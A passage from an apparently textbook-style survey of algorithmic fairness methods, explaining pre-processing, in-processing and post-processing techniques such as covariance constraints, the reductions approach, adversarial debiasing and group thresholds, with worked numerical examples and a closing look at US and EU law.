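Guessing would be right half the time. Men's and women's names also remained associated with career and family words. These results matter because a program that screens résumés can discriminate without using the word *she*. It can learn from past decisions to penalize one stereotypically female word, and then penalize similar words too. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations (*receptionist* was closer to *softball* than to *football*), but their correction mainly targeted the gender direction. That direction is a good way to detect bias, but Gonen and Goldberg argue that the bias remains after it is removed.

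### Effects on other criteria, and later methods

Making the data satisfy one criterion gives no control over the others. If a model learned Calmon and colleagues' altered data perfectly, its average score for black men would be about 40%, although the police rearrested 59% of them. The scores would be close to parity but far from calibrated. Calmon and colleagues set aside equal error rates and calibration as less relevant to pre-processing, because those criteria concern a model's predictions and no model exists yet, but an institution still has to check both after training.

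Later work on representations dealt with part of this problem. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to recover the protected attribute. They matched different objectives for that model to statistical parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* (2021) proved that any decision rule based on a representation can depart only so far from statistical parity, with a limit set by the mutual information between the representation and the protected attribute, which measures how much one reveals about the other. This limit covers combinations of features, which Feldman and colleagues' repair can miss.

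AIF360, an open-source toolkit, still includes both reweighing and Calmon and colleagues' optimization. *Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) showed theoretically that pre-processing outperforms post-processing under some mild assumptions. But some of the newest methods work on finished models. The 2026 method for counterfactually fair regression applies the theory of optimal transport to a trained model's predictions. Feldman and colleagues' repair uses an idea from the same theory, moving distributions together with as little change as possible, but applies it to the model's inputs.

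The change has been greater for text. A large language model computes each word's vector from the sentence around it, so developers have no fixed vector for *nurse* to neutralize. Instead, they try to change the model's behaviour with further training, and auditors test its decisions directly, as in the experiment with names on résumés.

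## Constraining the training procedure

An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. In-processing methods build fairness into that search, as either a penalty or a constraint:

minimize prediction error + η × unfairness, or

minimize prediction error, subject to unfairness ≤ c.

The number η sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce unfairness, while c sets a limit on unfairness. A limit such as "a gap of at most five points" is easier to explain to a regulator than "η = 5", which has no plain meaning.

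Both versions can measure the model's own decisions, so they catch cases that correcting the training data misses. Reweighing changed nothing at the firm that hired everyone with a certificate, but a limit on the gap in hiring rates would rule out a model that did the same. If the certificate were the only feature, the algorithm could make the rates exactly equal only by giving everyone the same chance of a job.

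Correcting a model after training can produce a less accurate result than constraining it during training. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which half of all borrowers repay. Group membership correctly predicts whether a borrower repays 90% of the time and payment history does so 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. The most accurate model uses group membership alone. Its predictions contain no other information, so a later correction based on them can satisfy equalized odds only by treating everyone alike, and is right half the time. A model constrained to satisfy equalized odds during training would use payment history and be right 80% of the time.

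### Why fair training is difficult

Methods such as logistic regression are easy to train because their error is a convex function of the model's weights. The function is shaped like a bowl, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill reaches the lowest point. A constraint preserves this property if averaging the weights of any two permitted models always gives a permitted model. Limits on selection rates usually do not meet this condition.

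| Applicant | Mathematics | Language | Mathematics only | Language only | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +3 | −1 | Admit | Reject | Admit |
| Group 1 | −1 | +3 | Reject | Admit | Admit |
| Group 2 | +1 | −3 | Admit | Reject | Reject |
| Group 2 | −3 | +1 | Reject | Admit | Reject |

Using either subject alone admits half of each group, but using the average admits all of group 1 and none of group 2. An algorithm searching among the fair models can therefore get stuck at one that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Small changes to the weights also tend to leave the selection rates unchanged until somebody crosses the threshold, so the algorithm has no information about which direction to move the weights.

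Woodworth and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best linear model whose yes-or-no decisions approximately satisfy equalized odds. The proof assumes that a certain problem in logic, refuting random K-XOR formulas, is as hard as computer scientists believe.

### Rebuilding naive Bayes and decision trees

The early methods modified particular algorithms. Naive Bayes estimates how common each feature is among positives and among negatives, then combines these estimates as if the features were unrelated once the outcome is known. In *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012) report that when naive Bayes was trained on American census data, the 19-point gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes grew to 34 points in its predictions. Removing sex from the inputs only reduced the gap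 to 28 points. The researchers attribute the increase to learning algorithms' tendency to discard infrequent patterns, such as those of high-earning women. Double counting probably contributes too, since naive Bayes treats "married" and "husband" as separate pieces of evidence.

Calders and Verwer tried three remedies in 2010. One adjusts the probability of a positive decision. Another trains a separate naive Bayes model for each group and then balances the two. The third treats the unbiased label as a hidden variable and estimates it by expectation maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden labels and refitting the model.

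The pair of models worked best. To balance them, the algorithm adjusts the rate of positive outcomes it assumes for each group until the gap in predictions between the groups is close to zero. Suppose 11% of women have high incomes, and one woman's features are four times as common among high-earning women as among other women. Her odds of a high income are 4 × 11/89, or about 0.49, so the model predicts a low income. If the algorithm raises the 11% to 25%, her odds become 4 × 25/75, or about 1.33, and the model predicts a high income. This method needs her sex as an input when it makes the prediction.

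In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (2010), Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy changed how the algorithm chooses the questions in a decision tree. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, and the algorithm normally picks the question that gives the most information about the outcome. Their version also measures how much information each question gives about the protected attribute. Suppose a question splits 200 employees into two halves. In the first half, 80% are successful and 80% are men, and in the second half both figures are 20%. The question gives 0.28 bits of information about success and 0.28 about sex. Another question splits the employees into halves with success rates of 75% and 25% and equal numbers of men and women in each half, so it gives 0.19 bits about success and none about sex. An ordinary algorithm would choose the first question, but one that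 subtracts the information about sex from the information about success would choose the second.

Kamiran and colleagues also relabelled the leaves, the final sets into which a decision tree sorts people. Suppose a file has 100 men and 100 women, and one leaf contains 20 women and 5 men. If 10 of these 25 people succeeded and the tree predicts failure for all of them, changing the leaf to "success" loses five correct predictions and narrows the gap in selection rates by 15 percentage points. An algorithm can compare leaves and first change those that narrow the gap most for each correct prediction lost. Kamiran and colleagues found less discrimination than with earlier methods and little loss of accuracy. Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando later extended leaf relabelling to forests of many trees.

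### A penalty on mutual information

Kamishima and colleagues wanted a method that would work with any model that outputs probabilities. They trained logistic regression to minimize

−(log-likelihood) + η × I(Ŷ; A) + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The first term measures prediction error, and the last is a standard guard against fitting chance patterns. The middle term is the mutual information between prediction and protected attribute,

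I(Ŷ; A) = Σ P(ŷ, a) ln [P(ŷ, a) / (P(ŷ)P(a))],

which is zero only when the two are unrelated. (In training, they add it up over everyone in the file.)

This penalty is much stronger for large gaps than for small ones. If a model selects 60% of men and 20% of women from a pool with equal numbers of each, the mutual information is 0.086. Changing the rates to 50% and 30% halves the gap but cuts the mutual information by three-quarters, to 0.021. Closing the rest of the gap therefore lowers the objective only slightly, unless η is large.

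Kamishima and colleagues calculate the penalty from average predicted probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions. This makes the penalty smooth enough to minimize with gradient methods, but groups with the same average probability can still have different selection rates, as can also happen with learned representations. Their model also has separate weights for each group, so it uses the protected attribute in every prediction.

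### The covariance constraint

Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, looked for a substitute for selection rates that would keep training convex and use the attribute only in training. A linear model draws a boundary between approval and refusal. Let d(x) be a person's signed distance from it, positive on the approval side. The constraint limits the covariance between this distance and the protected attribute:

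|(1/N) Σ (aᵢ − ā) d(xᵢ)| ≤ c,

where ā is the average of A. With two groups, the covariance equals the difference between their average distances, multiplied by the two groups' shares of the data. Distance here is the weighted sum of a person's features, so averaging two permitted models does give a permitted model.

The table shows three possible models for five applicants, two in group 1 (A = 0) and three in group 2 (A = 1).

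| Model | Distances in group 1 | Distances in group 2 | Covariance | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 4, 2 | 1, −1, −3 | −0.96 | 100% and 33% |
| Meets the constraint | 1, 1 | 5, −1, −1 | 0 | 100% and 33% |
| Approves everyone | 1, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 0.96 | 100% and 100% |

For the model in the middle row, the sum is −0.6 × (1 + 1) + 0.4 × (5 − 1 − 1) = 0. It meets even the strictest limit because one applicant far above the boundary offsets two just below it, yet its approval rates are as unequal as before. The last model has equal rates but violates the constraint. Zafar and colleagues write that equal selection rates make the covariance approximately zero in a large sample, but this isn't true in general. The covariance is a good substitute when distances are spread similarly within each group. If c is above zero, the algorithm can also reduce the covariance by shrinking every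 weight in proportion, which changes no decisions.

On the census data and the records of a bank's 41,188 marketing contacts, tighter limits brought selection rates closer together, often with little loss of accuracy. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed this link but did not derive it. On the census data, the models narrowed the gap by moving men out of the positive class and women into it. On the bank data, they only moved clients in the favoured age groups out of the positive class, because this reduced accuracy less.

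A bank might not want to lose likely customers this way, so Zafar and colleagues also proposed the reverse, minimizing the covariance while keeping the prediction loss within a factor of 1 + γ of the lowest possible. They intended this version for employers that rely on the defence of business necessity. The developer can also limit the loss for each person separately, for example to stop the algorithm from refusing anyone in the training data whom the unconstrained model approved.

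### Extending it to error rates

In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016), Zafar and colleagues adapted the constraint to false positive and false negative rates. For false positives, the constraint includes only people with Y = 0 who fall on the wrong side of the boundary, weighted by their distance from it. This makes the problem non-convex again. However, the constraint is a difference between two convex functions, and heuristics for such problems work well in practice, though they don't guarantee the best solution.

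In the test on the COMPAS data, the false positive rate without constraints was 18 points higher for black defendants and the false negative rate 30 points lower. Constraining both rates reduced the gaps to 3 and 11 points, while accuracy fell from 66.8% to 66.1%. A much simpler method, which retrained the model with ever larger penalties for the disadvantaged group's errors, reduced the gaps slightly more, to 1 and 9 points, with 66.0% accuracy. But on artificial data this method sometimes failed badly, in one case with an accuracy of 38%.

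One of the artificial data sets also showed that constraining a single error rate can widen the gap in the other. The unconstrained model had gaps between groups of 25 points in false positives and 14 in false negatives. Constraining false negatives reduced their gap to 4 points but widened the gap in false positives to 55. Constraining both brought the gaps to 1 and 6 points, and accuracy fell from 80% to 69%.

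Woodworth and colleagues proposed a relaxation that keeps the problem convex for linear models. It requires Cov(R, A) × Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) × Cov(Y, A), so the score R may correlate with group A only as far as the outcome Y explains the correlation. Darlington stated the same condition for correlations in 1971. As with his version, this one only approximates equalized odds when outcomes are yes-or-no.

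### A game between a learner and an auditor

Another way around non-convexity is to choose among models at random. In the college example, averaging the weights of the mathematics and language rules broke parity, but a college that tossed a coin to choose between the rules would still admit half of each group. With random choice, the expected selection rates are averages of the models' rates, so the constraints become linear.

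*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds a general method on this idea, first presented at a workshop in 2017. It treats training as a game between two programs. A learner tries to minimize the total penalty on its predictions, and an auditor changes the penalties so that unfairness raises the total.

1. The auditor starts with no surcharge for either group.
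2. The learner trains an ordinary model to minimize cost at the current prices.
3. The auditor measures how far the model violates each fairness constraint and raises the prices of the violations, up to a maximum.
4. They repeat these steps until neither could gain more than a small amount by changing its average strategy. The final classifier picks one of the learner's models at random for each prediction.

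For statistical parity, the auditor adds δ to the loss for a positive prediction, with a different δ for each group. Suppose a firm has equal numbers of male and female applicants, any error has a loss of 1, and the auditor sets δ at 0.3 for men and −0.3 for women. Hiring someone with a score R then has an expected loss of (1 − R) + δ, and rejecting them has an expected loss of R. Hiring has the lower expected loss when R is above (1 + δ)/2, which is 0.65 for men and 0.35 for women. The adjustment therefore amounts to a different threshold for each sex, if sex is one of the model's inputs. For equalized odds, δ depends on the recorded outcome as well as the group.

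Agarwal and colleagues proved that the result is nearly as accurate as the best randomized classifier that satisfies the constraints. The remaining unfairness towards a group shrinks as the group's training examples increase, so small groups get a weaker guarantee. The proof assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted error in every round, which is hard for many kinds of model. In practice, developers use standard training software and hope that it comes close.

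The method covers any criterion that sets linear limits on averages within fixed sets of people, such as everyone in a group who repaid. It doesn't cover calibration or predictive parity, because the set of people with a given prediction changes with the model. In tests on four data sets, it generally matched or beat the older methods that Agarwal and colleagues tried. *Fair Regression* (2019) extended it to numerical predictions.

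Randomness is a drawback because two people with identical records can get different decisions. With two groups, a developer can avoid it by training models with a range of fairness penalties and choosing one. The chosen model sometimes had larger gaps between groups on the training data than the randomized model, but performed about as well on new data. With four groups, there were too many combinations of penalties to try.

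### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training also uses two opponents, but the second is a model trained to predict the protected attribute. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) used such a model to remove group information from a learned representation. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) applied the idea directly to a model's predictions.

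The fairness criterion depends on the data given to the adversary. For statistical parity, the adversary gets only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also gets the true outcome, so the prediction helps the adversary identify a person's group only if it contains information about group that the outcome does not. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with the favourable outcome.

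Training adjusts the predictor's weights W in small steps. If g is the gradient of its own loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to W, each step moves the weights against

g − (projection of g onto h) − αh.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (2, 3) and h = (1, 0). An ordinary step would reduce both weights, and reducing the first would help the adversary. The projection of g onto h is (2, 0), and subtracting it from g leaves (0, 3). With α = 0.5, the last term changes this to (−0.5, 3), so the step raises the first weight slightly and lowers the second. This improves the prediction and makes the adversary's guesses worse.

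On the census data, with equalized odds as the target, the model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. (A false negative here is a high earner whom the model misses.)

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant, so the method worked as Zhang and colleagues intended. But it hardly helped high-earning women. The model recognized 327 of the 590 in the test data, up from 325, and reached equality mainly by missing 222 more high-earning men. If a bank used such predictions to offer credit, men would lose offers with almost no gain for high-earning women.

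Zhang and colleagues proved that the method achieves its criterion if both models converge and the adversary is as good as possible, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks rarely meet. They call the training "touchy" because poor settings quickly make it diverge. Their first attempts often came closer to statistical parity than to equalized odds, until they increased α gradually during training. Training can also appear to succeed only because the adversary is weak. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a stronger adversary might still recover some of the information that training was supposed to remove.

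### Lipton's objection

Many of these methods use the protected attribute in training but don't give it to the finished model as an input, so that the model avoids disparate treatment. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) argues that such a model has to discriminate through proxies.

This happens because a model that cannot see sex can only apply the average cost adjustment for people with the same features. Suppose some features are irrelevant to the job but more common in one sex. If 80% of the applicants with a given set of features are women, the average adjustment is −0.18 and the threshold is 0.41. If 80% are men, the threshold is 0.59. A woman with a score of 0.5 and typically male features therefore loses the job to a man with the same score and typically female features.

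Lipton and colleagues tested Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint on 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, and men averaged 11 years of it while women averaged 5. Women also tended to have longer hair. A model trained with the constraint hired men and women at nearly equal rates, partly by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hired some long-haired men with much less.

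They repeated the test with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science, after relabelling some of the admitted women as rejected to simulate prejudice. In the test data, 43 applicants lost their places because of the constraint, including five women whose interests, country or other features resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a model favours applicants from subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. A woman considering machine learning would then have a reason to avoid it, which could worsen the original imbalance.

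Lipton and colleagues prefer to use the protected attribute directly, with a separate threshold for each group. They proved that this is the most accurate policy for given selection rates. It also never ranks a weaker member of a group above a stronger one. On the admissions data, the thresholds did only slightly better than the constraint at equal accuracy, admitting women at 78.3% of the men's rate instead of 77.6%. But the thresholds, unlike the constraint, could reach near parity with a further loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. On census data, the constrained model still selected 7% of women and 24% of men, almost the same as without the constraint. This contradicts Zafar and colleagues' own results on similar data, and Lipton and colleagues attribute it to the approximation in the method.

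The main reply is that a lender may not know an applicant's race, and that courts may treat group thresholds as disparate treatment. Zafar's and Agarwal's teams both designed their methods for institutions in this position. Lipton and colleagues answer that a model able to reconstruct race from other features should be no less suspect than one that uses race directly. That seems right ethically, though a court may still distinguish between the two.

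Zafar and colleagues' limits on individual losses can also prevent some of the harm by protecting women whom the unconstrained model would have hired, at least in the training data. The objection does not apply to every method that hides the attribute after training. Žliobaitė and Custers's remedy for unequal pay would give hair length no weight because it includes the attribute during fitting. But it leaves any gap that education explains, so an institution that insists on equal selection rates without seeing group membership still has to rely on proxies.

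### Current use

The reductions approach and adversarial training have lasted best. Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, which has become a general open-source toolkit and still offers both methods in 2026. AIF360 also includes both, along with Kamishima and colleagues' penalty. Neither toolkit includes the original naive Bayes or decision tree methods, which each depend on one kind of model, whereas the reductions approach works with any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples.

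## Adjusting the outputs of a trained model

A county that buys risk scores from a vendor usually can't retrain the vendor's model, but it can change how it uses the scores. Post-processing methods do this by combining a finished model's scores or decisions with each person's group membership to produce new decisions that satisfy a chosen criterion. They ignore the features, so the same program can correct a decision tree, a neural network or a committee that assigns scores. To set up the correction, an institution needs only the predictions, outcomes and groups of past cases. Hardt and colleagues point out that aggregate figures are enough, so the institution could even protect individual records with differential privacy.

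### Changing only the uncertain decisions

In 2012 Kamiran, Karim and Zhang proposed a method that leaves most decisions unchanged. Some classifiers have a "reject option", which leaves cases undecided when the classifier is uncertain. The method uses those cases to reduce the gap between groups. Within a band around the decision threshold, it approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the favoured group. With a threshold of 0.5 and a band of 0.1 on each side, a woman with a score of 0.45 gets the job and a man with 0.55 does not. Decisions for scores of 0.7 and 0.3 do not change.

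In *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018) justify the method by assuming that a biased decision maker first judges merit and then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for group membership, which changes only borderline decisions. For example, if the pass mark is 50 and a manager takes five points off every woman, a woman who deserved 53 fails, but one who deserved 70 still passes and one who deserved 40 would have failed anyway. Kamiran and colleagues also describe a version that trains several models and treats any case on which the models disagree as uncertain.

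For a single model, the method is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men. The width of the band is difficult to choose. Kamiran and colleagues suggest estimating it from unprejudiced data, if any exist, or asking an expert. The default settings in AIF360's version target selection rates within five percentage points of each other. A width chosen that way depends on how far apart the groups' scores are, whether or not prejudice caused the difference.

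### The equalized odds algorithm

Hardt and colleagues' method can start from a model's yes-or-no decisions. The corrected decision may depend only on the original decision, the person's group and chance. For each group, that leaves two probabilities to choose: u, the chance of approving someone the model approved, and v, the chance of approving someone it refused. If the model's false positive rate in the group is f and its true positive rate is t, then

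new false positive rate = uf + v(1 − f), and

new true positive rate = ut + v(1 − t).

On a graph of the two rates, the points a group can reach form a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone; (f, t), where it keeps the model's decisions; (1 − f, 1 − t), where it reverses them all; and (1, 1), where it approves everyone. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie in both parallelograms. The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the four probabilities (two for each group), so a linear program can find the shared point with the lowest expected loss.

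Suppose half of each group would repay a loan and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. The model's false and true positive rates are (0.2, 0.8) in group 1 and (0.4, 0.6) in group 2. Group 2's parallelogram lies entirely inside group 1's, and the best point in it is (0.4, 0.6), where group 2 already is. The bank therefore leaves group 2 alone and reverses a randomly chosen third of its decisions about group 1:

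0.2 × ⅔ + 0.8 × ⅓ = 0.4, and 0.8 × ⅔ + 0.2 × ⅓ = 0.6.

Before the reversals, the bank decided 800 of 1,000 cases in group 1 correctly. The reversals make about 267 of those decisions wrong and fix about 67 of the others, which leaves 600 correct without benefiting anyone in group 2.

If only 30% of each group would repay, the best common point is (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone. For group 2, this is more accurate than following the model (70% against 60%), but the bank also has to give up the model's decisions about group 1, which were right 80% of the time.

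### Two thresholds and a coin

The bank has more options when the model outputs a score instead of a yes or no. Each threshold gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds produces the group's ROC curve. Equal opportunity requires only the same true positive rate, so the bank can meet it by setting a separate threshold for each group. Equalized odds requires both rates to match, so both groups must be able to reach the same point, but their curves may meet only at the ends, where the bank approves everyone or no one.

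Randomization lets the bank reach points below a curve. Suppose a threshold of 640 gives group 2 the rates (0.20, 0.75), while group 1's scores are more informative and could give it (0.20, 0.80). For group 1, a threshold of 680 gives (0.10, 0.60) and a threshold of 600 gives (0.30, 0.90). The bank approves members of group 1 who score above 680, refuses those below 600 and tosses a coin for the rest. This gives group 1 the average of the two pairs, (0.20, 0.75), which matches group 2. The bank has to discard some of the information in group 1's scores, because otherwise it would predict better for that group. At any false positive rate, a rule that satisfies equalized odds can have a true positive rate no higher than the lowest of the groups' curves.

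### What each criterion cost a lender

Hardt and colleagues applied these rules to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. The scores ranged from 300 to 850, and a borrower counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, so lending to someone who defaults costs it about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would not default.

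| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

When the lender used one score threshold for everyone, black borrowers who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Statistical parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity removed it and gave up less than a quarter as much profit as statistical parity did. Equalized odds reduced profit more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from the scores being most accurate for white borrowers. It also made loans slightly harder to get for borrowers in every group who would not default.

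These figures are better for comparing the criteria than for predicting a real bank's losses. At a score of 620, a common cut-off for the best loan rates, about 18% of people defaulted on some account, but only about 2% of new loans ended in default. Hardt and colleagues used the broader measure because it shows the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity more clearly.

### When a later correction is good enough

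A method that ignores the features sounds wasteful, but Hardt and colleagues proved that it loses nothing if it starts from the ideal score, which is each person's true probability of repaying given everything on file, including their group. Once that probability is known, the features say nothing more about whether the person will repay. For an imperfect score, the average loss of the corrected rule exceeds the lowest possible under equalized odds by at most

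2√2 × d,

where losses run from 0 to 1. To find d, compare the shares of people above a threshold under the actual and the ideal score, separately for each group and outcome, and take the largest difference at any threshold. If d is 0.01, the excess is at most 0.028.

Woodworth and colleagues showed that the method can perform badly without such a score. In their example of borrowers, correcting a model that uses only group membership produces predictions no better than chance, even if payment history predicts the outcome correctly 98% of the time and group membership 99%. With the earlier figures of 80% and 90%, the ideal scores would be as follows.

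| | Good payment history | Bad payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Group 2 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

A bank with these scores can set thresholds of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 2. It then approves exactly the people with good histories, satisfies equalized odds and is right 80% of the time. (It also refuses people with a 69% chance of repaying while lending to others with a 31% chance, which shows how much the criterion can demand.)

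Keeping the scores doesn't always help. If the bank restricts its model to a single feature, perhaps for simplicity, the model will again choose group membership and the history will be lost. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend constraining the model during training on half of the data, then using the other half to correct any remaining unfairness. Their examples may be unusual, though. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found no sign of the problem in several large census datasets, perhaps because modern methods already produce nearly ideal scores from such tables.

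### The cost in public safety

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, asked which rule a court should use to prevent violent crime while satisfying a fairness criterion. Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released, and let c be the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes and assumed to be less than 1. Detaining the defendant has an average net benefit of p − c. Without a fairness criterion, the court should therefore detain everyone whose p is at least c, whatever their race.

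Statistical parity requires the court to detain the same share of each group. The best way to do this is to detain the riskiest members of each group, so each group has its own risk threshold.

The proof for equal false positive rates needs one more step. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20% risk and releases people in the same group with a 60% risk. Eight of the ten would not commit a violent crime. If the court instead releases the ten and detains 20 of the riskier people, eight of whom also would not, the false positive rate stays the same. The court fails to prevent two crimes but prevents 12 others, so ten more detentions prevent ten more crimes. Since c is less than 1, that is an improvement. The court can keep making such exchanges until it detains everyone in the group above a certain risk and nobody below it. The groups' thresholds will almost always differ, because their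 risks are distributed differently.

To estimate the downside of fairness constraints, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a new risk model, without race as an input, on data about 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants.

| Criterion | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
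|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Statistical parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

A single threshold has drawbacks too. Under it, 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants were detained. Among those who would not go on to commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

The increases in crime are relative to the safest rule and count only crimes that led to an arrest. They also depend on the court having just two options, jail or release. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a court could reduce errors for every group by collecting better data, or make errors less harmful by supervising risky defendants in the community. Their calculation leaves out long-term effects, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's family or neighbourhood.

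### Keeping scores calibrated

Group thresholds change decisions without changing what the scores mean. An institution that publishes scores for others to interpret may want the scores themselves to be fairer. Calibration and equalized odds conflict when base rates differ, so Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, kept calibration and relaxed equalized odds to a single condition. The institution can equalize across groups the average score of people who turn out negative, the average shortfall from 1 among people who turn out positive, or one weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues proved that equalizing two different weighted sums is impossible unless the scores are perfect.

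Suppose a parole board has calibrated scores for women and men, and wants the women who would succeed to have the same average score as the men who would succeed. One algorithm pursues this goal by making the scores less accurate for the group that has the more accurate ones. It picks a random share α of that group and replaces their scores with the group's base rate of success.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men |
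|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of those who succeed | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Average shortfall from 1 among those who fail | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The women's base rate is 0.5, so α is (0.4 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or one half. Half of the women, chosen at random, now get a score of 0.5 regardless of their records. The scores are still calibrated, because half of those women will fail, but the gap in the bottom row has doubled.

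Sometimes no value of α is large enough. If the men who succeed have an average score of 0.6, giving every woman 0.5 would not close the gap. Pleiss and colleagues encountered this when they tried to equalize false positives in the COMPAS data. On income data, equalizing one kind of error between men and women increased the difference in the other. The method had little downside only on heart disease data, where the weighted errors of middle-aged and older patients were already almost equal. Pleiss and colleagues called the results unsettling and suggested that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates. They also proved that no other calibrated method could do better without improving the model for the group it serves worse.

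### Deciding by chance

Randomness makes averages equal but can be hard to defend in an individual case. Small and colleagues give an example based on credit scores, rescaled so that typical values are below 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has.

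Small and colleagues replace the fixed coin toss with a probability of getting a loan that rises smoothly with the score, while keeping the group error rates equal. This removes the sudden jumps and gives applicants a reason to improve their scores, but it still leaves some decisions to chance. Equal opportunity and statistical parity usually don't require randomness, because a separate threshold for each group satisfies them.

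### Levelling down

In the example with 1,000 people in group 1, the bank achieved equality by making 200 more mistakes, which helped nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and object to it most strongly where accuracy is valuable in itself. If a hospital's software misses a larger share of cancers in one group of patients than in another, making it miss the same share in both by worsening its results for the second group would satisfy equal opportunity, but no patient would be better off.

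They propose setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the minimum true positive rate is 75%, the bank can leave group 1 at 80% and raise group 2 from 60% to 75% by approving 37.5% of the people in group 2 whom the model refused. This also raises group 2's false positive rate from 40% to 62.5%, but the bank doesn't harm group 1 merely to close a gap. The remedy is less useful when places are limited, because an employer with ten jobs cannot hire more people from one group without hiring fewer from the other.

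Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when the institution can't improve its features or data any further, so their argument about incentives doesn't apply here. By then the loss can't lead to better data about group 2, and people in group 1 are still worse off.

A correction can also change everyone's treatment in ways that fairness measures don't show. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's version of group thresholds to consumer loan data. One model had predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. The correction made the rates almost equal, but it also raised predictions of default from under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income band, twice the true rate. Part of the increase occurred because the tool was set to maximize a different measure of accuracy.

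Narla also found that it matters which data are used to set the thresholds. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. In a small set of school records, thresholds based on the training data widened the gap between the sexes from 24 percentage points to 36, while thresholds based on separate records reduced it to less than one point.

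### Using the protected attribute to decide

All these methods require information about each new person's group. An institution may not have that information, or it may be illegal to use it.

In the United States, Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that race-specific thresholds in court would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court has since made that test harder to pass in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down the use of race in admissions at two universities. Private employers face more explicit rules, as the 1991 ban on race-norming also forbids using different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and its regulations generally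 prevent them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement has reduced the pressure on institutions to correct a gap, but has not reduced the legal risk of using group thresholds to do so.

European law treats collecting the protected attribute and using it to make decisions as separate questions. Data protection law restricts the processing of sensitive data such as ethnic origin, health and religion. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems when they strictly need such data to detect and correct bias, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The exception suits a correction made during development much better than a threshold that depends on every new applicant's ethnicity.

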